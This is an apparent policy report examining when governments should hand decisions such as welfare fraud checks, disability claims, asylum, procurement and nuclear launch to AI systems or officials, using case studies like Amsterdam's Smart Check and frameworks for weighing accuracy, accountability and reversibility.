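Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The predictive model used 15 facts about each applicant and was trained on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In its first tests, it wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. The team gave some past cases less weight, which evened out the errors between Dutch and other applicants. Internal tests then suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

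In 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications while a caseworker reviewed each one separately. The model flagged more people than planned and was no better than the caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. It was also biased in a new direction, against women and Dutch nationals. The project manager wanted about 12 more months to improve it. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because continuing with a biased algorithm would have been hard to justify. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

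Smart Check was easy to withdraw because the caseworkers had never stopped doing the job. The city had also decided in advance that the model would count as a success only if it was unbiased and better than the staff. The city lost about €535,000, much less than Robodebt cost.

However, Amsterdam went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the model wrongly flagged in the pilot. The Pulitzer Center found that the city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases and then postponed it several times. Returning a decision to officials makes it safer only if they decide better than the system did, and the pilot gave little reason to think they would.

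### A tool that failed and carried on

AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration* describes a 2026 study by Marta Choroszewicz and Antti Rannisto, who observed a project in Finland's public administration for nearly a year and a half. The project team was building a tool based on a language model to help benefits staff navigate scattered and changing guidance. The tool repeatedly broke down and never became accurate or consistent enough, but the project continued.

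The researchers identified nine justifications that kept it going. Five were about the tool, such as claims that it would save money or improve staff well-being, and four were about innovation, including the value of speed and experiment. When the tool failed, the team described this as learning, and as it continued to fail, they argued that its success depended on staff improving their AI skills and the organisation changing its working practices.

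Some of this may have been reasonable, since new software often fails at first and staff need training. But it meant that no result could count against the tool. This was a single project and the tool only advised staff, so the study can't show how common the pattern is. Smart Check's manager also wanted more time, but Amsterdam had a test that the model could fail and an elected politician who had to defend the model in public.

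### How the way back closes

Suppose an agency receives 200,000 claims a year and has 400 examiners, who decide 500 each. It buys an AI system and keeps only 100 examiners. A few years later, a court bans the system. The agency hires 300 people the same day, but they need a year of training before they can decide anything. That year, the remaining 100 examiners decide 50,000 claims, and 150,000 people are left waiting. Once the recruits are ready, the agency can only keep up with new claims. If every examiner then works 10% faster, the agency clears an extra 20,000 claims a year, so the backlog lasts another seven and a half years.

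If the agency had kept 250 examiners, the backlog would have been 75,000 and lasted just under four years. A minister who expects a long backlog has a strong reason to keep a faulty system running. Wuttke and colleagues warned about this dependency. A legal power to stop the system, such as the one the EU's AI Act requires, does little to reduce it.

Even if the staff are still there, the records can make the delegation hard to undo. The agency may have reorganised its files for the software, storing each claim as a set of extracted fields and a summary, but an examiner who takes over needs the doctor's original letter and a note of what the claimant said on the phone. To go back to paper, the Dutch student grants office would have had to redesign every step it had standardised for the computer.

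A contract makes it harder for an agency to leave a supplier if it runs for years, charges for early exit or keeps the agency's data in a format that only the supplier's software can read. A supplier can also withdraw a model that an agency still wants. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. The company's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice, which leaves an agency little time to test a replacement on the claims it handles. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that doesn't give an agency the right to run them.

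### Skills that fade without practice

Some of the best evidence of skill loss comes from a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer. Four hospitals gave them AI that highlights possible growths. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

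*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss. It also warns that the patients were not randomly assigned, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal change might explain some of the decline. The speed of the decline is concerning, but it is also a reason for caution about the result, because three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a fifth of their detection rate.

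Pilots have worked with automation for longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. Their hands-on control and instrument reading were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Deciding a disability claim is closer to these mental tasks. Both studies also tested people who had learned the work before the automation arrived, but an examiner hired after that may never learn it.

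### Keeping a way back open

An expiry date makes a delegation lapse unless somebody renews it. In Lewis's data, agencies that were meant to be temporary ended at about 3.7 times the rate of others, holding other factors constant. But a date alone doesn't guarantee an early end. The 11 of the 63 New Deal organisations that had an expiry clause still lasted 21.6 years on average, compared with 29.8 for the rest. With so few cases, the gap may also reflect what those organisations were for.

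For an AI system, the clause should require the agency to show that the system still works better than the alternative, and should end the permission if the agency can't. A review is weaker, because the system stays in use whatever the reviewers find. The Dutch data-sharing law, for example, will have the country's usual review after five years, though the minister also promised a check of its safeguards after one (Dutch government, *Senate approves Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024). An expiry date also isn't credible if nobody else can do the work, so it needs a staffing plan.

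Keeping trained people is probably the most useful safeguard and certainly the most expensive. In the example above, keeping 150 more examiners would cost €9 million a year if each costs €60,000, which may be a large part of what the agency hoped to save. A team of eight could recheck a random 2% of the 200,000 claims and might well discover a fault, but it couldn't take over from the system. An agency could reduce the cost by sharing a reserve with other offices, or by giving its examiners the hard cases that the system shouldn't decide. However, examiners who see only hard cases may get slow at ordinary ones.

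Drills test whether people can still do the work without the system. Since 2013, US aviation regulators have encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. A benefits agency could have its examiners decide a few hundred ordinary claims each month without the system, and track their speed and accuracy. If the system is more accurate than the examiners, using their decisions would harm some claimants. The agency can prevent most of that harm by comparing each decision with the system's before sending any letters, and referring disagreements to a senior examiner.

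Keeping old versions of a system helps an agency correct past decisions, even after it has stopped using the system. Amsterdam gave journalists several versions of Smart Check but could not legally share applicants' data, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real cases and returned only totals. The journalists found that the model had also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, which the city's documents had not mentioned. An agency that rents a model through a supplier's website would need a contract that lets it or an auditor run such tests on past versions for as long as claimants can appeal.

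None of this helps if nobody is willing to stop the system. In November 2024, journalists reported that a predictive model at Sweden's social insurance agency was discriminating in its choice of people to investigate for fraud. The agency suspended the model only after the data protection authority got involved in June 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

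### When reversal should be hard

A central bank's promise of low inflation is credible because ministers can't overrule the bank just before an election. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve terms of up to 14 years. More generally, according to Boin and colleagues' summary of Lewis's later work, new agencies last longer if they sit outside existing departments, have leaders with fixed terms and limit how many appointees come from one party. Lewis saw a drawback in this, warning that presidents face "an accumulation of agencies over which they have little control".

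Central banks suit such protection because their main task is narrow, anyone can look up the inflation rate, and decades of experience show how they behave. Even so, governments usually keep some power to overrule them. British law lets the Treasury give the Bank of England orders on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but such an order is too public to give casually, and it lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it.

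Few AI systems meet these conditions, since suppliers replace them every year or two and their behaviour can change with each version. But an agency can make a system hard to alter and easy to withdraw. For example, a minister could be allowed to switch off the disability software at any time and return the claims to examiners. Any change to the software's instructions would need approval from a body outside the ministry and would be permanently recorded. A minister might still switch off an impartial system to give its work to loyal officials, so the examiners who take over would need the protection from political dismissal that the Pendleton Act introduced.

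## Which decisions should go to neither an AI system nor an official?

Too many US state agencies work out how to use AI before asking whether to use it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026). An even earlier question is whether an agency needs to judge the case at all.

| Who or what settles the matter | Example | What officials still do |
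|---|---|---|
| The legislature | Congress sets US income tax rates itself | Collect the tax |
| A jury | Citizens decide whether a defendant is guilty | A judge rules on the evidence and usually passes sentence |
| The person affected | Disabled people in England can take their care budget as money and hire their own carers | The council sets the budget |
| A lottery | In 2008 Oregon drew names for places in Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes | Check that the winners qualify |
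| A plain entitlement | New Zealand pays a state pension from 65, whatever a person's income | Check age and residence |
| Nobody | The UN Convention against Torture allows no exceptions, even in war | Prosecute breaches |

Officials still do some work in every row of the table, but checking a birth certificate takes much less discretion than judging how much help a person needs, so there are fewer opportunities for bribery, capture or error.

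### Reasons to keep a decision from both

Some questions have no correct answer for an expert or a model to find. Polish physicians and psychologists disagreed about whether "basic life needs" include relationships. If a legislature leaves the phrase vague, whoever decides disability claims makes that choice. Voters can remove legislators whose answer they dislike, but not a disability board or a model. But elections protect small groups poorly. The Dutch parliament passed the childcare benefit laws that ruined thousands of families, and took years to fix them.

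A government can also put such a question to randomly chosen citizens. In 2017 an Irish citizens' assembly of 99 members and a chair recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and the next year 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution. A jury, unlike the assembly, makes the decision itself. Juries are hard to capture because nobody knows who will serve until the court draws the names, and jurors have no career in the job that anyone could threaten. But they seldom give reasons, so they are barely accountable. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that juries had tried. The judges agreed with the jury 78% of the time, and in most of the other cases the jury was more lenient. The more lenient juries may have made mistakes, or they may have thought the law too harsh.

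Other choices belong to the person who has to live with them. A competent adult can refuse a life-saving operation even if the surgeon, or a predictive model, is right about the odds. With home care, the resident also knows things the council doesn't, such as whether help matters more in the morning or at night. This argument fails when the choice mainly affects somebody else, as in child custody, or when the person can't understand the choice.

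Some powers are dangerous whoever holds them, because a government can't choose its successors. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept a detailed population register that recorded religion, for ordinary administrative reasons. The German occupiers used it to find Jews, and about three-quarters of the country's Jewish population died. Leaving religion out of the register would have helped in a way that better officials or better software in 1938 would not. But leaving out such data also makes bias harder to detect. Amsterdam could discover that Smart Check was biased only because it knew applicants' sex and nationality.

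Sometimes nobody can choose better than chance. In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 scientists review 25 grant applications the way the US National Institutes of Health does, and found no agreement between reviewers of the same application. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the study suggests that ranking good proposals is largely guesswork, though reviewers may still be able to recognise bad ones. In 2022 the British Academy began a trial that fits this evidence, in which reviewers reject weak applications for small grants and a lottery picks from the rest.

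A lottery also makes it possible to learn what a programme does. About 90,000 people in Oregon entered a lottery for roughly 10,000 health insurance places, and researchers could compare winners with losers without the selective-labels problem that affects studies of bail. Over about two years, insurance reduced depression and medical debt but had no clear effect on blood pressure. An official who picked the sickest applicants might have done more good, but would have made that comparison impossible. Lotteries still need auditors, because insiders can rig them. Eddie Tipton, a security director for a group of American state lotteries, wrote code that let him predict winning numbers and was not caught for years.

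### What Congress may not give away

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing that power to anyone else. Since 1928 courts have applied the lenient "intelligible principle" test, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws under the doctrine only in 1935. In June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it upheld, six to three, a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. A private company calculates what telecoms firms must pay into the fund, and the court accepted this because the Federal Communications Commission keeps the final say. An agency could probably defend a supplier's AI system in the same way if the agency's officials were free to reject the result.

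Under the narrower major questions doctrine, judges want clear words from Congress before they read a law as granting a power of vast economic or political importance. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a law allowing the president to "regulate … importation" in an emergency did not allow tariffs. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

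However, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine (King, Farah and Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*). The Regulatory Review now calls the doctrine "more tenuous", and Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, considers its future far from settled.

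Both doctrines can keep a decision with Congress, but neither depends on whether an official or a program would otherwise make it. If Congress clearly gives an agency a power, the doctrines do little to stop the agency from passing the work to an AI system. Caputo's proposal to reserve some questions for humans would therefore need a separate law.

### What the EU bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, and adding a human reviewer doesn't generally make them lawful. The original eight bans have applied since February 2025. A 2026 amendment added two more, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*. The new bans cover systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They also cover systems that lack adequate safeguards and could foreseeably be made to create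 such content, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The table groups related bans together.

| Banned use of AI | The same aim without AI |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation, or exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty | As wrong |
| Scoring people's social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated or disproportionate ways | As wrong |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality | As wrong |
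| Inferring religion, politics, sexual orientation and similar traits from faces or other biometric data | As wrong |
| Creating child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | As wrong |
| Collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build a recognition database | Hardly possible by hand |
| Inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons | Normal for a teacher or manager |
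| Live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious cases | Normal on a small scale |

The last three bans make sense only for machines. Legislatures never had to ban police officers from following everyone in a city, as a network of cameras can, because an officer can recognise only a few dozen faces.

The other practices banned by Article 5 are objectionable because of their aim, but the article doesn't stop officials from pursuing that aim without AI. In the Chinese city of Rongcheng, residents started with 1,000 points, and local staff recorded many of the good and bad deeds that changed their scores. An EU city that copied this system on paper would not break Article 5. Even a computerized version might be legal under the article, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as deducting ten points for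 each fine. Discrimination and privacy law might still apply, but a legislature that objects to social scoring should ban it whether it is done by officials, simple software or AI.

### Who should be able to launch nuclear weapons?

In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

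The wording covers the decision but not the advice behind it. An AI system could detect an attack, estimate its size and draft the options, and a president who picked one within minutes would still formally be in control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The Trump administration made a similar promise in May 2026, but nobody has agreed on what such promises rule out.

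Governments have been reluctant to go further. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demanded human control over nuclear command systems. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France complained that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI.

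Washington and Beijing have continued to talk, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement is broader than one on nuclear weapons alone, but vaguer. Governments have still made no formal commitment to renounce launch by algorithm, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

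The case against letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons is strong. Nobody can test such a system properly because, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out, there is no data on fighting nuclear wars. Nobody can reverse a launch, either. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

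But Petrov was there to check the machine, and he didn't have the power to launch. In the United States, only the president has that power. The president may ask for advice but doesn't need anyone's agreement, and military leaders must then carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. They could refuse an illegal order, though they would have only minutes to decide whether it was illegal. Nobody has measured how accurately a president decides whether to launch, either.

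Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* that the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch was partly a safety measure, because it stops a rogue commander from launching. It offers no protection against a rash president. In a poll cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority. Scott Peters, a member of Congress, has proposed that the defence secretary should have to certify that an order for a first strike is valid and legal. He admits in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person* that this trades speed for restraint. The check is also fairly weak, because presidents choose their defence secretaries and can dismiss them. Other members of Congress have proposed forbidding a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised one.

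The two kinds of launch need different answers. A president who is considering a first strike usually has time to consult, so the decision could go to Congress, or the country could rule out striking first. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, although a promise is easier to break than a law. The main argument against giving up the option is that some American allies rely on it to deter a conventional invasion. That is a serious argument for keeping the option, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to one person.

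Retaliation is harder, because a missile can arrive in about 30 minutes and Congress can't meet in that time. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that AI advice should be compared with what a president has now, and might be an improvement. Automating part of the response could also help, because leaders who trust the automated system have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. By most accounts, the Soviet system called Perimeter could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. But a fault in such a system could start the war it was meant to deter. A country whose weapons can survive an attack, for example on submarines, can avoid much of this dilemma by waiting until it is sure the attack is real.

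### What refusing to delegate costs

People can die when no one is allowed to judge individual cases. An emergency department that treated patients by lottery would make some people with heart attacks wait behind people with sprained ankles, even though any nurse could tell them apart. In decisions about public benefits, the cost is mostly money, so it is easier to calculate.

Suppose a country has a million pensioners, 300,000 of them poor, and wants to give each poor pensioner €500 for heating. Under a means test, a quarter of the poor never claim, and the office wrongly refuses 5% of those who do. The office makes no wrong payments, and each claim costs €40 to process. A universal payment costs €2 per person to run. The government could also pay everyone and have the tax office recover the money from better-off pensioners. Recovery works 90% of the time and costs €10 per better-off pensioner.

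| Arrangement | Poor pensioners missed | Kept by the better-off | Administration | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means test | 86,250 | €0 | €9m | €116m |
| Means test with no wrong refusals | 75,000 | €0 | €9m | €122m |
| Universal payment | 0 | €350m | €2m | €502m |
| Universal payment, taxed back | 0 | €35m | €9m | €194m |

An official or AI system that made no mistakes would help only 11,250 of the 86,250 people whom the means test misses, because the rest never apply. Software could help more of them by finding poor pensioners in tax records and paying them without a claim, but the records would have to be complete.

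The plain universal payment reaches everybody but is expensive. If the health service can buy a year of healthy life for €30,000, the €350 million that goes to better-off pensioners could buy nearly 12,000 such years. Taxing the payment back reduces that waste to €35 million, or about €400 for each extra poor pensioner reached. Incomes still have to be assessed, but the tax office already does that, and a mistake there doesn't leave a poor pensioner without heating while they appeal.

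Britain has tried something close to three of these arrangements. For years it paid nearly all pensioners a winter fuel payment. In 2024 the government limited the payment to pensioners on certain means-tested benefits, even though about a third of the households entitled to the main one, Pension Credit, weren't claiming it. In 2025 it went back to paying nearly all pensioners in England and Wales, and told the tax office to recover the money from those with incomes above £35,000.

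## How can the criteria be combined into a choice?

When a case does need judging, the six criteria rarely all favour the same decision-maker. An AI system may decide disability claims more accurately than examiners and take no bribes, yet leave claimants with nobody to question. Somebody then has to decide how much loss of accountability the extra accuracy justifies.

In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) treat the routines of officials and agencies as algorithms, so a government chooses between a human algorithm and a digital one for a particular task. They consider three ways to make this choice: the balancing test that American courts use for due process, cost-benefit analysis, and a checklist of criteria.

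### Balancing and pricing

The balancing test comes from the case of George Eldridge, whose disability benefits SSA stopped in 1972 because it believed he was no longer disabled. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first, but the Supreme Court disagreed in 1976. A2J Clinic Library's *Mathews v. Eldridge* quotes the principle that due process requires only "such procedural protections as the particular situation demands". To decide which protections are required, a court weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision along with how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost.

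An agency could use the same test to compare an official with an AI system. Suppose the official costs €100 per claim and wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims, and each wrong refusal costs the claimant €6,000. The average cost per valid claim is €100 plus 10% of €6,000, or €700. If the AI system costs €5 per claim and wrongly refuses 8% of valid claims, the average is €485.

The claimant's stake is the same whether software or an official decides, and software usually costs less than staff. Coglianese, in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, therefore expects the test to come down to which process is more accurate. However, software can be the better choice under the test even when it makes more mistakes than the officials. A system that wrongly refused 11% of valid claims would do so, but at a cost of €665 it would still come out ahead.

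Nobody can do this sum without measured error rates. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluation as Due Process* that an agency probably violates due process if it adopts AI without measuring them. They also draw on two older criticisms of the test. Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that its focus on accuracy leaves out dignity, transparency and social trust. Danielle Citron objects that courts apply it to one case at a time, while a small change to a program can affect millions of people.

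In principle, cost-benefit analysis would include all these effects by putting a price on each. Coglianese doubts that agencies can always do this sensibly. A system might be cheaper and more accurate overall but make more mistakes about members of a racial group that has long faced discrimination. An official could express the savings and the unfairness in euros, but the result of subtracting one from the other may not mean much.

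### The checklist and its preconditions

Coglianese and Lai prefer the checklist, which they call multicriteria decision analysis. An official rates the existing human process and its proposed replacement on every criterion, perhaps with a plus, a plus-minus or a minus, and compares the ratings. The method covers more criteria than the balancing test and doesn't require measuring them all in a common unit.

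The checklist should cover how well each process does the agency's job, how it treats the people it decides about, and how it affects everyone else. A wrongly issued pilot's licence, for example, endangers passengers who never dealt with the licensing office. Capture and error correlation don't appear by name in these three categories, so an agency would have to add them.

Before comparing anything, the agency should check that machine learning can do the task at all. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, set four preconditions:

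- The agency has the money, computing power and expertise to build, test and oversee the system.
- It can state the goal precisely, including any trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Coglianese's warning here is the child-resistant medicine bottle. Regulators set a standard for keeping children out, and many adults found the bottles so hard to open that they left them open.
- It has data on many similar cases. X-rays of miners' lungs meet this condition better than asylum claims, which can each turn on unique circumstances.
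- The data resemble the cases to come. A model trained in normal years may forecast badly in a pandemic, though people may too.

These preconditions apply best to predictive models. Fixed rules need no training data, and a language-model agent can apply a statute without being trained on thousands of the agency's old files. But the agency still needs cases with known answers to test either one, and a language-model agent given a vague goal will supply the missing details itself.

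### Who sets the weights?

A checklist doesn't produce a decision when its ratings conflict. The obvious next step is to turn the ratings into numbers and add them up. Suppose an agency scores its officials and an AI system from 0 to 10, with higher scores being safer. The AI system scores 2 for accountability because its supplier keeps no record of how it reached each decision and its refusal letters give no reasons.

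| Criterion | Officials | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 9 |
| Accountability and contestability | 6 | 2 |
| Resistance to corruption | 5 | 8 |
| Resistance to capture | 6 | 7 |
| Independence of errors | 6 | 5 |
| Reversibility | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 35 | 37 |

The AI system scores two points higher than the officials, but if accountability counts double, the officials lead by 41 to 39. An agency that knows which answer it wants can find weights that produce it, and the table will look objective.

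The legislature or an outside body should set the weights before anyone sees the scores. Dropping the numbers doesn't solve the problem, because an official who reads a list of pluses and minuses still weighs them, only privately. The agency should also publish the weight at which the result changes, so that a member of parliament can dispute it without understanding the software. Here, the officials score higher overall if accountability counts for more than one and a half times as much as each other criterion.

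Canada's government uses scores for a narrower purpose. Its mandatory questionnaire, described in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the answers determine the system's impact level. This level measures how much harm a system could do, but not whether officials would do less.

### Minimum conditions

A more basic objection is that some of these criteria shouldn't be traded for money. In the €665 example, the agency would save €9.5 million on 100,000 valid claims but wrongly refuse 1,000 more people, who have a legal right to the benefit, while the savings would go to others.

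People usually reply, correctly, that governments already make such trades. Any budget for examiners means that some refusals will be rushed and mistaken. That is a reason to notice the trades, and a legislature can still forbid the worst ones by setting minimum conditions that any human or AI decision-maker must meet before its scores are considered.

Suppose the agency in the table requires at least 4 on every criterion. The AI system fails on accountability, so the officials keep the decision despite their lower total. To meet the requirement, the system has to become more accountable. If the agency pays for full records and proper reasons, and this raises the system's accountability score to 6, its total rises to 41 and it wins under both methods.

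Minimum conditions can give silly results as well. A system with 10 on five criteria and 3 on the sixth would lose to an office with 4 on everything, by a total of 53 to 24. There should be few of them, and they should protect people from harm that later payment can't repair. A plausible list for benefit decisions would be:

- A named person answers for the method.
- Anyone refused can reach an official who has the original evidence and the power to reverse the decision.
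- Tests show no more wrongful refusals than the current process makes, overall or for any large group.
- The agency can take the work back before people run out of money.

Officials should have to meet the same conditions. An office whose judges treat similar claims very differently might well fail them. If both options fail, the agency still has to decide the claims, so it should use whichever option does less harm for now and set a deadline for fixing it.

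New Zealand's social ministry mainly uses minimum conditions to decide what to automate. Its current standard for automated decisions took effect on 7 May 2026, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). The ministry must assess accuracy, reliability, bias and discrimination before it automates a decision, and automation must not create extra burdens for the people affected. If the ministry can't remove bias or reduce it enough, people must take a substantial part in the decision. Anyone who challenges a result gets a human review that can look beyond the automated step. But the ministry's chief executive can approve exceptions.

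### Who fills in the checklist?

The agency that rates the options often stands to keep the savings. This matters in the United States because each federal agency decides for itself which of its AI uses count as high-impact, and under the current rules only those uses must follow the minimum risk-management practices set by the White House budget office (OMB). *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces these practices through the Biden and Trump administrations.

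Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the Department of Energy reclassified its two high-impact uses in operation, which exempted them from the requirements. Both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so the new classification may be right, but the department didn't need outside approval to make the change.

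In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact. OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic supplies the decision's justification, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology replied that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will strongly influence who is hired. The experiments on human review support that worry. OPM's argument depends on careful review, yet the exemption removes the duty to test whether reviewers catch mistakes. Canada avoids this problem by also covering systems that only assist an officer, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

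Agencies don't always favour automation, though. OPM wrote its memo because it thought some agencies were "overly cautious", and staff who fear for their jobs have a reason to rate software too low. An auditor who answers to the legislature could check for both biases if the agency had to hand over the evidence behind each rating. Green's proposal for public approval before use would have a similar effect.

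### Three decisions compared

Checklists work better on single decision rights than on whole fields. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Spectrum of AI Integration* that the risk of using AI may vary more within a field, such as benefits, than between fields. The table and verdicts below apply the six criteria to three decision rights and are not findings from any study. The software is a fixed-rule program for the tax penalty and a language-model agent for the asylum claim and the contract.

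| Safer choice on | Late tax return | Asylum claim | Public contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Software | Unknown | Software on price, unknown on quality |
| Accountability and contestability | About equal | Officials | Officials |
| Corruptibility | Software | Unclear | Unclear |
| Capture | About equal | Officials | Unclear |
| Error correlation | Officials | Officials | Officials |
| Reversibility | Software | Officials | Officials |

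**A fixed penalty for a late tax return.** Suppose the law imposes €100 on anyone who files after the deadline without a good excuse. A program should issue the penalty and an official should hear the excuses. The program needs only the deadline and the filing date, and having a clerk with no discretion issue the penalty would add cost and a chance to do favours. The program's errors will be correlated, so if the tax office's website fails on the last evening, 50,000 people may be fined at once. But the office can cancel all €5 million in penalties the next morning.

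Confidence in this verdict can be high, as long as the office has to prove that its records are right. The share of unappealed penalties that are wrong is the fact most likely to change the verdict. If a random check of 1,000 unappealed penalties found 20 mistakes, a better reminder about appeals might be enough. If it found 200, the office should ask people for their excuses before fining them, or the legislature should reconsider the penalty.

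No AI system should currently refuse asylum on its own. In the United States, an applicant must have a "well-founded fear" of persecution, which must be both genuine and reasonable. A vendor can't show that its system judges this accurately, because courts rarely learn what happened to the people they turned away. Wrongly deporting someone may also be impossible to put right. One misleading report about a country could lead the system to reject every claim from that country, and a minister could make the system stricter with a single hidden instruction.

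A single official is a poor safeguard too, because asylum judges in the same city differ widely in their decisions. One remedy is to refuse a claim only if two judges, deciding separately, both reject it. If each judge wrongly refuses 30% of valid claims and their errors are unrelated, together they would wrongly refuse 9%. But if each also wrongly grants 30% of invalid claims, together they would wrongly grant 51%, so a legislature would have to decide which mistake is worse. In the meantime, AI could help find evidence about conditions in applicants' home countries and identify judges whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'.

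There are strong reasons not to let an AI system refuse claims on its own, though the case for leaving them to a single judge is weak. The system might reasonably make the first recommendation if, in a blind trial using the same full files, it agreed with panels of experienced judges much more often than single judges did, including on claims from unfamiliar countries. An independent body would have to control its instructions.

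How a public contract should be awarded depends on what the government is buying. For 10,000 identical laptops, a program can check that each bid meets the specification and pick the lowest price. For a hospital, somebody has to judge the design, the bidders' experience and their promises about the future. Officials should make that decision after they and an AI system have scored the bids separately and the officials have explained any large disagreement.

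The software's resistance to bribes protects a tender less than it seems to, because the software can't correct a tender that someone rigged earlier, as allegedly happened at AKSHI, and bidders can practise on a commercial model before they submit. If the model's developer or one of the developer's competitors is bidding, using the model to score bids also creates a conflict of interest for the agency.

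Confidence is fairly high for laptops and low for hospitals. A good test would randomly assign tenders to officials alone or to officials with an AI score, then compare price, delays and defects years later. Engineers could inspect the finished work for defects, as Olken's did by digging up Indonesian roads. If the AI-scored contracts were cheaper and no worse, and the winners weren't concentrated among a few firms, the system should have more influence over the choice.

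### Handing over in stages

An agency can hand over a decision gradually so that it doesn't rely entirely on its checklist. It should begin by measuring its own staff's performance, which many agencies have never done. Ho and colleagues report that nearly half of US food-assistance denials in 2023 were improper or came without adequate notice.

Government auditors who called the IRS for tax advice in the late 1970s found that about 87% of the answers were correct. The IRS has run its own system of test calls since 1988, and by 2023 it was reporting 90.4% accuracy on tax-law questions. State unemployment offices have no comparable system, though their callers need correct answers just as much.

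The next stage is parallel running, in which the AI system decides every new claim for some months but nobody acts on its decisions. Officials decide the same claims without seeing the system's answers. Amsterdam tested Smart Check this way. An expert panel then examines the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, since the system and the officials may have made the same mistake.

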